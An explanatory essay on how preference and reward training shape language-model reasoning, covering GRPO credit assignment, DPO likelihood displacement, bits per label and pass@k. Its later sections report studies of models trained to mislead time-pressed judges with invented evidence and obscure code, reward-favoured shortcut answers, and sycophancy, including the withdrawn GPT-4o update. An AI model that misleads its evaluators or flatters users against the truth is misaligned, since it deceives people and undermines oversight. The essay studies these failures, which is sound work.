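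When the only reward comes at the end, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as Mishra and colleagues prove. If 30% of responses in the group are right, each token of the failed response gets −0.30, including the tokens that count the false positives correctly. In a right response, GRPO reinforces the opening pleasantries as strongly as the decisive step. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as wasting updates on uninformative tokens and diluting the signal at the decisive ones.

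Averaging over many responses recovers much of the missing credit. Suppose that 60% of the responses that count the false positives reach the right answer, compared with 30% of all responses. A correct response gets an advantage of +0.70 and a wrong one gets −0.30, so the average advantage of the counting step is 0.6 × 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.30 = +0.30. Training makes the step more probable overall, even though it penalizes the step in 40% of the responses that contain it. Uniform credit is noisy, but in its simple form it changes a step's probability in the right direction on average. The noise matters most when a step is rare or training is short, because there may be too few examples for the errors to cancel.

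A critic makes it possible to calculate the same credit from a single response. The critic estimates the chance of a right answer from the text so far, and each step's credit is the change in that estimate. In the failed response, an accurate critic's estimate would start at 0.30, rise to 0.60 after the counting and fall to 0 after the bad division. The counting gets +0.30 and the division −0.60, which add up to −0.30, the advantage of the whole response.

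According to Mishra and colleagues, using a critic doubles the memory and computation required. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that critics are hard to train when only the last token earns a reward. Some methods instead estimate the value of an intermediate point by having the policy finish the response from there several times and counting the successes. *Know When to Stop* (2026) lists two such methods, VinePPO and SPO. It also describes VPPO, in which a separate model locates the first wrong step so that training can reward everything before it and penalize the rest.

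*DRACO* (2026) shows how credit was redistributed across the seven steps of one response. A rubric had five checks, each citing the steps it concerned. GRPO would have given every token an advantage of 1.0. DRACO kept the total the same but gave the two steps cited only by a passed check three times the weight of two steps also cited by failed checks.

Mishra and colleagues go further and suggest that GRPO is poorly suited to learning which step of an argument matters, but their experiment supports this only indirectly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and found that the updates from a group of responses lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight members. This finding about the geometry of the updates doesn't show how often a valid step became less probable, and the model still learned faster with larger groups.

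Better credit assignment also wouldn't remove the shortcut in response C. The critic predicts the reward, which here depends only on the final number. The chance of a right answer might be 10% before the sentence "9% of healthy people test positive, so the answer is about 9%" and close to 100% after it. An accurate critic would therefore give this invalid step about +0.90. To penalize the step, the developer needs a reward that depends on the reasoning.

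### Training on the comparisons directly

The ideal solution also makes it possible to skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin by taking its logarithm and solving for the score:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

This gives the score that would make a policy the ideal one. Computing Z would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is impractical. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels:

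P(B preferred to A) = σ(β ln(π(B) / π_ref(B)) − β ln(π(A) / π_ref(A)))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, as it was for the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss over all comparisons. The policy's own probabilities take the place of the score, so DPO needs no separate reward model. It also needs no sampling during training, since it can use a fixed set of labelled pairs.

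The worked example confirms the algebra. Training multiplied B's probability by 8.6 and A's by 0.157. The logarithms of these factors are 2.15 and −1.85, which differ by 4. Multiplying that difference by β = 0.5 gives 2, the original gap between the scores.

DPO therefore has the same limitation. If the judges looked only at the final number, they preferred B to A as often as they preferred C to A. A model that fits those comparisons exactly still produces C four times as often as B.

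In practice, reinforcement learning and DPO treat the KL penalty differently. In reinforcement learning, the penalty is a separate term subtracted from the reward for everything the policy writes, whereas in DPO, β only determines how large a change in probabilities corresponds to a given gap in scores. If every judge prefers B to A, no finite gap minimizes the DPO loss, so further training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart.

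### How the preferred response can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on how B's probability has changed relative to A's, so the loss can improve even as B becomes less probable. Suppose training on the pair "B over A" moves the example policy from A 0.90, B 0.02, C 0.08 to A 0.09, B 0.01, C 0.90. A's probability falls to a tenth of its old value and B's to half, so the ratio of B to A rises fivefold and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37. But the policy now produces the valid argument half as often as before, and the probability that A and B lost has gone to C, which wasn't in the comparison.

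Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report that DPO lowers the probabilities of both responses.

Part of the fall can have a purely mathematical cause. Developers often fine-tune the model on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference model. A set of responses has its highest average log probability under the distribution that matches them, so if fine-tuning has already produced that distribution, any later change to the model's distribution must lower the average. Such a fall may be harmless if the lost probability moves to equally good responses.

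Other causes are more worrying. Each DPO update pushes up the log probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one. When the two are similar, they share words and internal representations, so pushing down one also lowers the other. Razin and colleagues tested this with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely.

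In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They scored each pair of responses by how similar the model's internal representations of them were, and removing the highest-scoring pairs largely prevented the drop.

Where the lost probability goes depends partly on how probable each response already was. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from most responses to the most probable one other than the rejected response. In the screening example, that response is C.

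So the matched reasoning pairs that help a reward model pick out the right feature may also be the most likely to lower the probability of the valid response in DPO. A reward model avoids this problem because its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Razin and colleagues studied refusals and short answers rather than worked solutions, so it is still unclear how much the problem affects matched reasoning pairs. A developer using such pairs should at least track the probability of the preferred responses during training, as well as the gap.

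### What DPO does for reasoning

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, none of which depends much on multi-step reasoning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews later work and reports that DPO has tended to degrade performance in mathematics and reasoning. It suggests that displacement is especially harmful there because only a few responses are correct. The probability that a good summary loses can easily move to another good summary, but most alternatives to a correct calculation are wrong.

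The clearest experiment is in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). It used Llama-2-70B-Chat and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 55.6% of the test problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and a program paired solutions that had the right final answer with solutions that had a wrong one. Plain DPO on these pairs raised accuracy to 61.8%, slightly less than the 63.5% from training the model to imitate the solutions supplied with the dataset.

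The researchers then added a second term to the loss, which raises the log probability of the preferred solution. Accuracy rose to 73.1% on the same pairs. The preferred solutions became more probable during training, whereas under plain DPO they had become less probable. This fits the view that displacement limited DPO's accuracy, although the extra term also changes training in other ways.

The rejected solutions also helped. Training only on the model's own correct solutions gave 65.2%, about 8 points less than training with the combined loss. Imitating correct solutions also made wrong ones more probable, presumably because the two share much of their text. Training on comparisons teaches the policy which of two similar solutions to avoid, which imitation alone can't do.

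Pang and colleagues repeated the procedure with fresh solutions from the newly trained model, which also became the new reference model. Accuracy reached 78.0% in the second round, 81.1% in the third and 81.6% in the fourth. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so fresh solutions helped more than extra pairs from the old model. Accuracy also rose from 12.5% to 20.8% on the harder MATH problems and from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

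It is less clear whether the added term is generally necessary. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) also trained models on repeated rounds of comparisons, and found that adding the term lowered performance. Without it, a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters reached 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH. The best results came from starting with a model that had already gone through three rounds of supervised training on solutions. That may have reduced the need for the term, but Pang and colleagues also tried starting from a fine-tuned model, and plain DPO still reached only 60.3%.

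By 2026, the repeated version was an established approach. *LegalDrill* (2026) cites five papers from 2024 and 2025 that suggest it can improve reasoning. Other researchers have changed the loss to limit displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) does this after observing that plain DPO can lower both probabilities in a model trained on ordinary preference data.

These gains are in the accuracy of final answers. Pang and colleagues state that they had no measure of correctness for the steps leading to those answers. If they had applied their method to the screening question, about four in five of the preferred responses in the first round would have been versions of C, and the extra term would have directly raised the shortcut's probability.

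## Estimating how much binary labels can teach

### Bits per comparison

A developer can estimate roughly how many comparisons a correction needs before collecting any. Information theory measures a message by the uncertainty it removes, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. A binary label carries at most one bit, and less if the developer could have predicted it or if the judge sometimes makes the wrong choice.

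Suppose a judge objects to one of ten equally likely faults in a model's responses, and the developer has only the labels to work out which one. Identifying it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The most efficient method halves the list of possible faults with each comparison. In the first comparison, one response contains five of the faults and the other contains the remaining five, so the judge's choice rules out the five in the preferred response. If the judge is always right, this method takes at most four comparisons.

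A judge who is right with probability p supplies at most this many bits per comparison:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At 73% accuracy that comes to 1 − 0.33 − 0.51, or 0.16 bit, and the developer needs at least 21 comparisons.

| How often the judge is right | Most bits per comparison | Fewest comparisons to single out one fault of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.014 | 235 |
| 73% | 0.16 | 21 |
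| 95% | 0.71 | 5 |
| 100% | 1 | 4 |

The hurried judges in the earlier example chose response B over response C 57% of the time, and the careful judges did so 95% of the time. One careful judgement is therefore worth about 50 hurried ones. A developer may do better to pay for more time per comparison than for more comparisons.

These minimums are hard to reach in practice. A developer who asks the 73% judge each of the four questions 11 times and takes the majority answer to each uses 44 comparisons and finds the right fault only 82% of the time. That figure assumes the mistakes are independent. If a flaw is hard to see and every judge misses it, more votes don't help.

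### Choosing prompts and pairs

The figure of 21 also assumes that the developer can construct every pair to specification. Pairs sampled at random from the model are much less useful, because few contain exactly one valid response. If the reasoning is valid in 2% of responses, only 3.9% of pairs qualify, and a developer who wants 1,000 such pairs has to sample about 25,500. If it is valid in half the responses, half the pairs qualify, and about 2,000 are enough.

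The shortcut in response C makes the problem worse. The policy from the previous section writes response A 90% of the time, B 2% and C 8%. If its responses are paired at random, 81.7% of pairs contain two responses of the same kind, 14.4% pair A with C, 3.6% pair A with B, and 0.32% pair B with C. The judge therefore compares the shortcut with a wrong answer 45 times as often as with the valid method.

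A program can set aside every response with the wrong final answer before a judge sees any. One in five of the remaining responses is B and four in five are C, so 32% of random pairs contain one of each, a hundred times the earlier share. The developer has to generate ten times as many responses, but this usually costs much less than a judge's time. The program can also label B and C as better than A without a judge, which frees the judges for comparisons that require reading the argument.

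The developer can also choose prompts on which the model reasons validly about half the time. The model may already use the base rate fairly often on some questions about screening tests, fraud alarms or drug tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect for verifiable rewards. With the same total number of sampled responses, training on problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models tested. However, the model may learn to use base rates only where it was already inclined to. Testing it on the harder prompts would show whether this has happened.

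### What unlimited scoring adds

Once the reward model is trained, it can score as many responses as the developer likes, but those scores add no human judgement beyond the original comparisons. The 64,832 comparisons behind OpenAI's 2020 summarization model hold at most 64,832 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. If the judges were right 73% of the time, the comparisons would hold at most about 1.3 kilobytes.

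The reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, so it contains a lot of information that the judges' labels don't. It may already represent the difference between a correct and an incorrect use of Bayes' rule, in which case the labels only need to establish that judges prefer the correct one. This is presumably why a few thousand comparisons can be enough to train a useful reward model. But if the labels don't show whether judges liked response B for its method or for its tone, using the reward model to score more responses won't show it either, because every score will rest on the same assumption.

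The scores can help a developer decide which pairs to label next. When the predicted preference is near 50%, the reward model can't predict the label, so the label might provide close to a full bit of information if the model was trained on few similar pairs. But if the prediction is near 50% because judges can't tell such responses apart, another label adds almost no information. The score gap is small in both cases, so the developer would have to show a few of the pairs to more careful judges to find out which cause applies.

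### The case that rewards carry too little

Some researchers have used the same kind of counting to argue that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information relative to the computation it uses. Their figures are for verifiable rewards.

*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how much information binary rewards can supply. It tests low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters called an adapter. One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 responses to each. At one bit per response, the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter had 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information, and training it worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. By the same count, the 5.3 million responses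 used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Most tokens become fairly predictable as training goes on, so he estimates that each supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single right-or-wrong reward, which is less than 0.0001 bit per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower. Ord suspects that, as a result, models will improve less on other tasks than on the ones they train on. He also stresses that these figures are upper limits on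 what a model could learn, and that much of the text used in pretraining is of little value.

A reward supplies a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it supplies 0.47 bits on average, at 2% 0.14, and at 0.1% only 0.01. A correct response shown to the model supplies more information the less likely the model considered it. If the model gave the response a probability of 50%, it supplies one bit, at 2% it supplies 5.6, and at 0.1% it supplies 10. So when a model hardly ever reasons validly, a few written examples can teach it far more than the same number of rewards. This is a good reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning and turn to rewards once the model succeeds fairly often.

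Like a program's check, a comparison supplies at most one bit, however long the two responses are, and it supplies most when the outcome is hardest to predict. But a program can check new responses indefinitely, while each new comparison takes a judge's time, so an estimate for RLHF should count the labels, not the responses that the reward model later scores. Comparisons are also noisier than checks. Their one advantage is that they can supply information even when the model never succeeds, because a judge can still prefer the less bad of two wrong responses, while a program that marks both as wrong supplies no information.

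### The case that a few bits are enough

The number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. Much of what a model learns from predicting text is about details such as which synonym a writer happened to choose, while a right-or-wrong reward is only about whether the response solved the problem. If the developer cares about solving the problem, one bit from the reward may be worth thousands from predicting text.

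A pretrained model may also need very few bits. If it already writes the valid method 2% of the time, singling that method out takes log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. It doesn't have to learn arithmetic, English or the meaning of a false positive from the rewards. This would explain why reinforcement learning can improve a language model greatly within a few hundred training steps, even though it looks far too slow from the counts above. Using it to teach a model language from scratch would be impractical, because that would take far more bits than rewards can supply.

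*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how training could separate the useful bits from the rest. Only the features of a response that affect the reward are correlated with it. Over many fresh samples, the effects of these features add up, while those of other features cancel out. Imitating a written solution provides no such separation, so the model has to treat the wording and the method as equally important. This account is consistent with Pang and colleagues' finding that rejected solutions also helped.

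Morris and colleagues tested how few parameters they could train and still improve a model. Their method, TinyLoRA, combines each weight matrix's most important directions in fixed random ways and trains only the few numbers that set the strength of each combination. Layers can share these numbers. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

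The 15-point gain probably overstates the improvement in reasoning. Another table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from earlier work, and at 91.8% after training 13 parameters on a different set of problems. The gap between the two baselines suggests that much of the 15-point gain comes from prompting or formatting. The results on harder tests are more convincing. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when every parameter was trained.

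The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four responses to each and three passes through the data. That makes 90,000 rewards, which carry at most 90,000 bits, while the resulting change consists of 13 numbers that fit into 208 bits. A shortage of information therefore can't have limited this run. But 208 labels might not have been enough, because the algorithm needed many noisy rewards to find those numbers.

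It is also unclear what the 13 numbers changed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and needed only a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in mathematics.

The argument about well-aimed bits applies to preference labels only to the extent that judges base their choices on the reasoning. If judges prefer B to A partly for B's cautious tone, part of the information in each label is about tone. A few bits can be enough to correct a reasoning error, but the developer has to make sure the labels reflect that error.

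### New abilities or better selection

If so little information can improve a model's answers, perhaps the training only selects among things the model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. The model tries each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each try:

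pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99.4%. Measuring pass@k at a high k can therefore reveal abilities that a model rarely shows. If training had added new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original model misses even after hundreds of tries.

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but as the number of tries (k) grew, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell.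 On a hard competition test, the starting model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

Pass@k would count response C as a success, and with hundreds of tries some answers will be right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the starting model got 25 of these problems right at least once, and 24 of those had at least one solution that was valid throughout. The trained model also got 25 right, 23 of them with at least one valid solution. The sample is small, but it makes it unlikely that the starting model succeeded mostly by luck.

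By contrast, a model distilled from the written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its starting model at every k. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, since a written solution can contain a step that the model being trained would almost never have tried.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. Training typically samples about eight responses per problem. If just one is right, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model's responses less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. In their experiment, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks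 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also looked for gains hidden by this loss. Early in training, the model began solving some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the starting model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that the decline depends on the choice of training problems, but weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

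Other findings from 2026 are also mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, always choosing its most probable next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the untrained model solved each of the 29 within 64 tries. The paper also finds that longer training modestly improves reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

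Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internal activity of a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from that activity. Given a faulty solution and a correct one, a classifier identified the faulty one about 80% to 84% of the time, with no clear trend over training, even though the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, contrary to the pattern in larger models, but this is a difference of only three problems out of 128. The first measurement came 200 steps into training, so the study could have missed an early change. In contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable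 in the first few measurements and clearly present by the end.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new abilities by making the model more reliable at smaller tasks it can already do. Suppose a valid answer to the screening question takes four steps, and the model gets each right 38% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all four right in 2% of responses. If training raises each step to 90%, it will get all four right in 66%. On a forty-step problem, the same improvement would take the model from practically never succeeding to succeeding 1.5% of the time. Whether this counts as better selection or a new ability depends on whether one looks at the individual steps or the whole problem.

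Both sides can agree that common reinforcement learning algorithms make no progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof of this, and the reweighting formula implies the same limit for preference training.

Someone correcting a reasoning error can check for this before buying any labels. If the model writes response B 2% of the time, about 26 of 256 samples will have the right answer, and about five of those will be valid. A person can read 26 responses in an afternoon. If none of them is valid, the true rate of valid responses is probably below about 1.2%, and comparisons between the model's own responses will rarely include the method they are meant to teach. It would then be better to fine-tune the model on some valid solutions, written by people or a stronger model, before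 collecting comparisons.

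## Errors that judges miss or reward

The estimates in the previous section assumed that a judge picks the better response more often than not. That may be false for the screening question, because many people would make response A's mistake themselves. A judge who makes the same mistake will sincerely prefer A, so the label will match the judge's preference but favor the worse response.

### What a persuaded judge teaches

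Suppose three-quarters of judges find A persuasive and choose it over both B and C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A then scores ln 3, or 1.10, higher than the others. With β = 0.5, ideal training multiplies A's probability relative to theirs by 9. Although every stage of the procedure works as designed, the policy's probability of writing A rises from 90% to 98.8%, while that of the valid method falls from 2% to 0.24%.

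The outcome depends on how many judges prefer the right answer. This table assumes that judges treat B and C alike:

| Judges who prefer the right answer to A | A after training | B after training | C after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 95.3% | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 60% | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| 75% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 72% |

When judges pick the correct response less than half the time, the usual ways of strengthening the signal, such as majority voting, make the labels less accurate. If each judge independently picks A, the response with the wrong calculation, 75% of the time, a majority of five picks it about 90% of the time. Replacing binary labels with scores or written comments wouldn't fix this, because the same judge would give A the higher mark out of ten and praise its wrong calculation.

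Judges can also miss an error they wouldn't make themselves, and their labels then reward whatever makes a response convincing. Forced choice makes this worse, because judges who can't tell which response is better must still pick one, and their pick is recorded as a preference. Letting them abstain would help, but only when they realise that they can't tell.

### An experiment with judges short of time

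In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, 34 on average.

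The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using three rewards. For reading, one reward model learned from 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons, and another learned from people's verdicts on single answers, each presented with an argument. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest official tests. This imitated human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Only the Chatbot Arena reward came from pairwise labels.

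The researchers then had people judge the model's responses, from before and after training, to 250 questions per task. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per response. The ten programmers, all students with experience in Python, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written a response.

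| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong responses that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on single answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase in that column. The judges didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's responses (558 seconds against 540).

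The judges' comments help explain the result. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. It also argued consistently for one answer, while the original sometimes switched between answers. The trained programming model wrote more tangled programs with fewer helper functions. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear structure let judges find the mistake.

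Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a better reward, based on whether they chose the right answer or passed every official test. People judged 160 of the 250 questions again. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong responses that judges accepted rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Because the training algorithm was the same, this is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem. The harm was also similar whether the reward came from comparisons, single verdicts or simple tests, so the binary comparison can't be the main cause.

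The time limit makes the reading result less general. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so the judges could only search it for support. Even before training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on two-option questions. Wen and colleagues reply that much of the feedback used to train and compare models comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on it. The two models were also small and are now outdated, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer ones. The 2026 studies described next used newer models and looked at one way of winning a judge's approval, agreeing with the user.

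### Labels that reward agreement

Suppose a user writes, "The test catches 90% of cases, so I'm 90% likely to be ill, right?" Response A is now also appealing because it agrees with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

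*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* examines whether preference labels encourage models to agree with users. GPT-4 rated 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, and a statistical model used those features to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

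"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested 266 common misconceptions, comparing responses that convincingly agreed with them to responses that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the agreeing responses were the best of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. In the screening example, response A might beat "No, it's about 9%" but lose to a full explanation.

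More recent evidence suggests that judges favor agreement less strongly than this implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three preference datasets validated the user's claims. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose judges came from five countries.

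The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, judges favoured agreement by more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the gap ranged from 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena to 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in both prompts and judges, so the comparison can't show which difference matters more.

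Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model can learn the wrong lesson even from correct labels. If most users in a dataset are right, judges will correctly prefer responses that agree with them, and the model may learn to agree with users whether or not they are right. The fault then lies in the label format, which doesn't record that agreement was good only because the user was right.

### How training amplifies a small preference

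A weak average preference for agreement can still have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the ideal solution of the training objective increases agreement with a false claim exactly when the average of exp(score/β) is higher among the policy's agreeing responses than among its corrections. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few very persuasive responses can decide the outcome.

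Suppose a policy corrects the user half the time and otherwise agrees, using one of ten equally likely responses. Judges prefer the correction to each of nine of these responses 55% of the time, but the tenth is so well written that they prefer it to the correction 95% of the time. Overall, the correction wins half of its comparisons with the agreeing responses. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the tenth response's probability relative to the correction's by 361, and that of each of the other nine by 0.67. The trained policy agrees with the user 97% of the time, nearly always with the tenth response.

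Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the scores favoured it and less common on the others. Optimization therefore amplifies whichever behaviour the scores favour, which on most of these prompts was correcting the user.

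Some sycophancy appears before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 open models at successive stages of training. Even models with no fine-tuning moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, but they largely kept a correct answer when a user merely objected to it. Every fine-tuned model gave way to such objections more often, and this was already true after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced the behaviour in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

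One such increase has an unusually clear explanation in the training data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that OLMo-3-7B abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. About half of the training pairs were labelled without anyone judging the responses. The preferred response always came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model. The large model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. After training on these pairs alone, OLMo abandoned correct answers 35% of the time, and swapping the labels cut this to 0.6%.

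The researchers found no examples in the data of a model giving way like this, and only 4% of the pairs involved more than one turn of conversation. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did. The label marks the large model's response as better, which is usually right, but training also passes on other consistent differences between the two models. More careful judges wouldn't have helped, because each pair looked harmless. The problem came from the contrast between the two models and from the binary label, which can't show which differences are worth learning. A developer could have caught it by testing both models for sycophancy before using their responses.

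### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour responses that agree with them.

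The checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because users liked the model. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it relied largely on the same kind of approval as the new reward and was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

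OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The thumbs data probably contributed, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has given no figures for the effect of each change.

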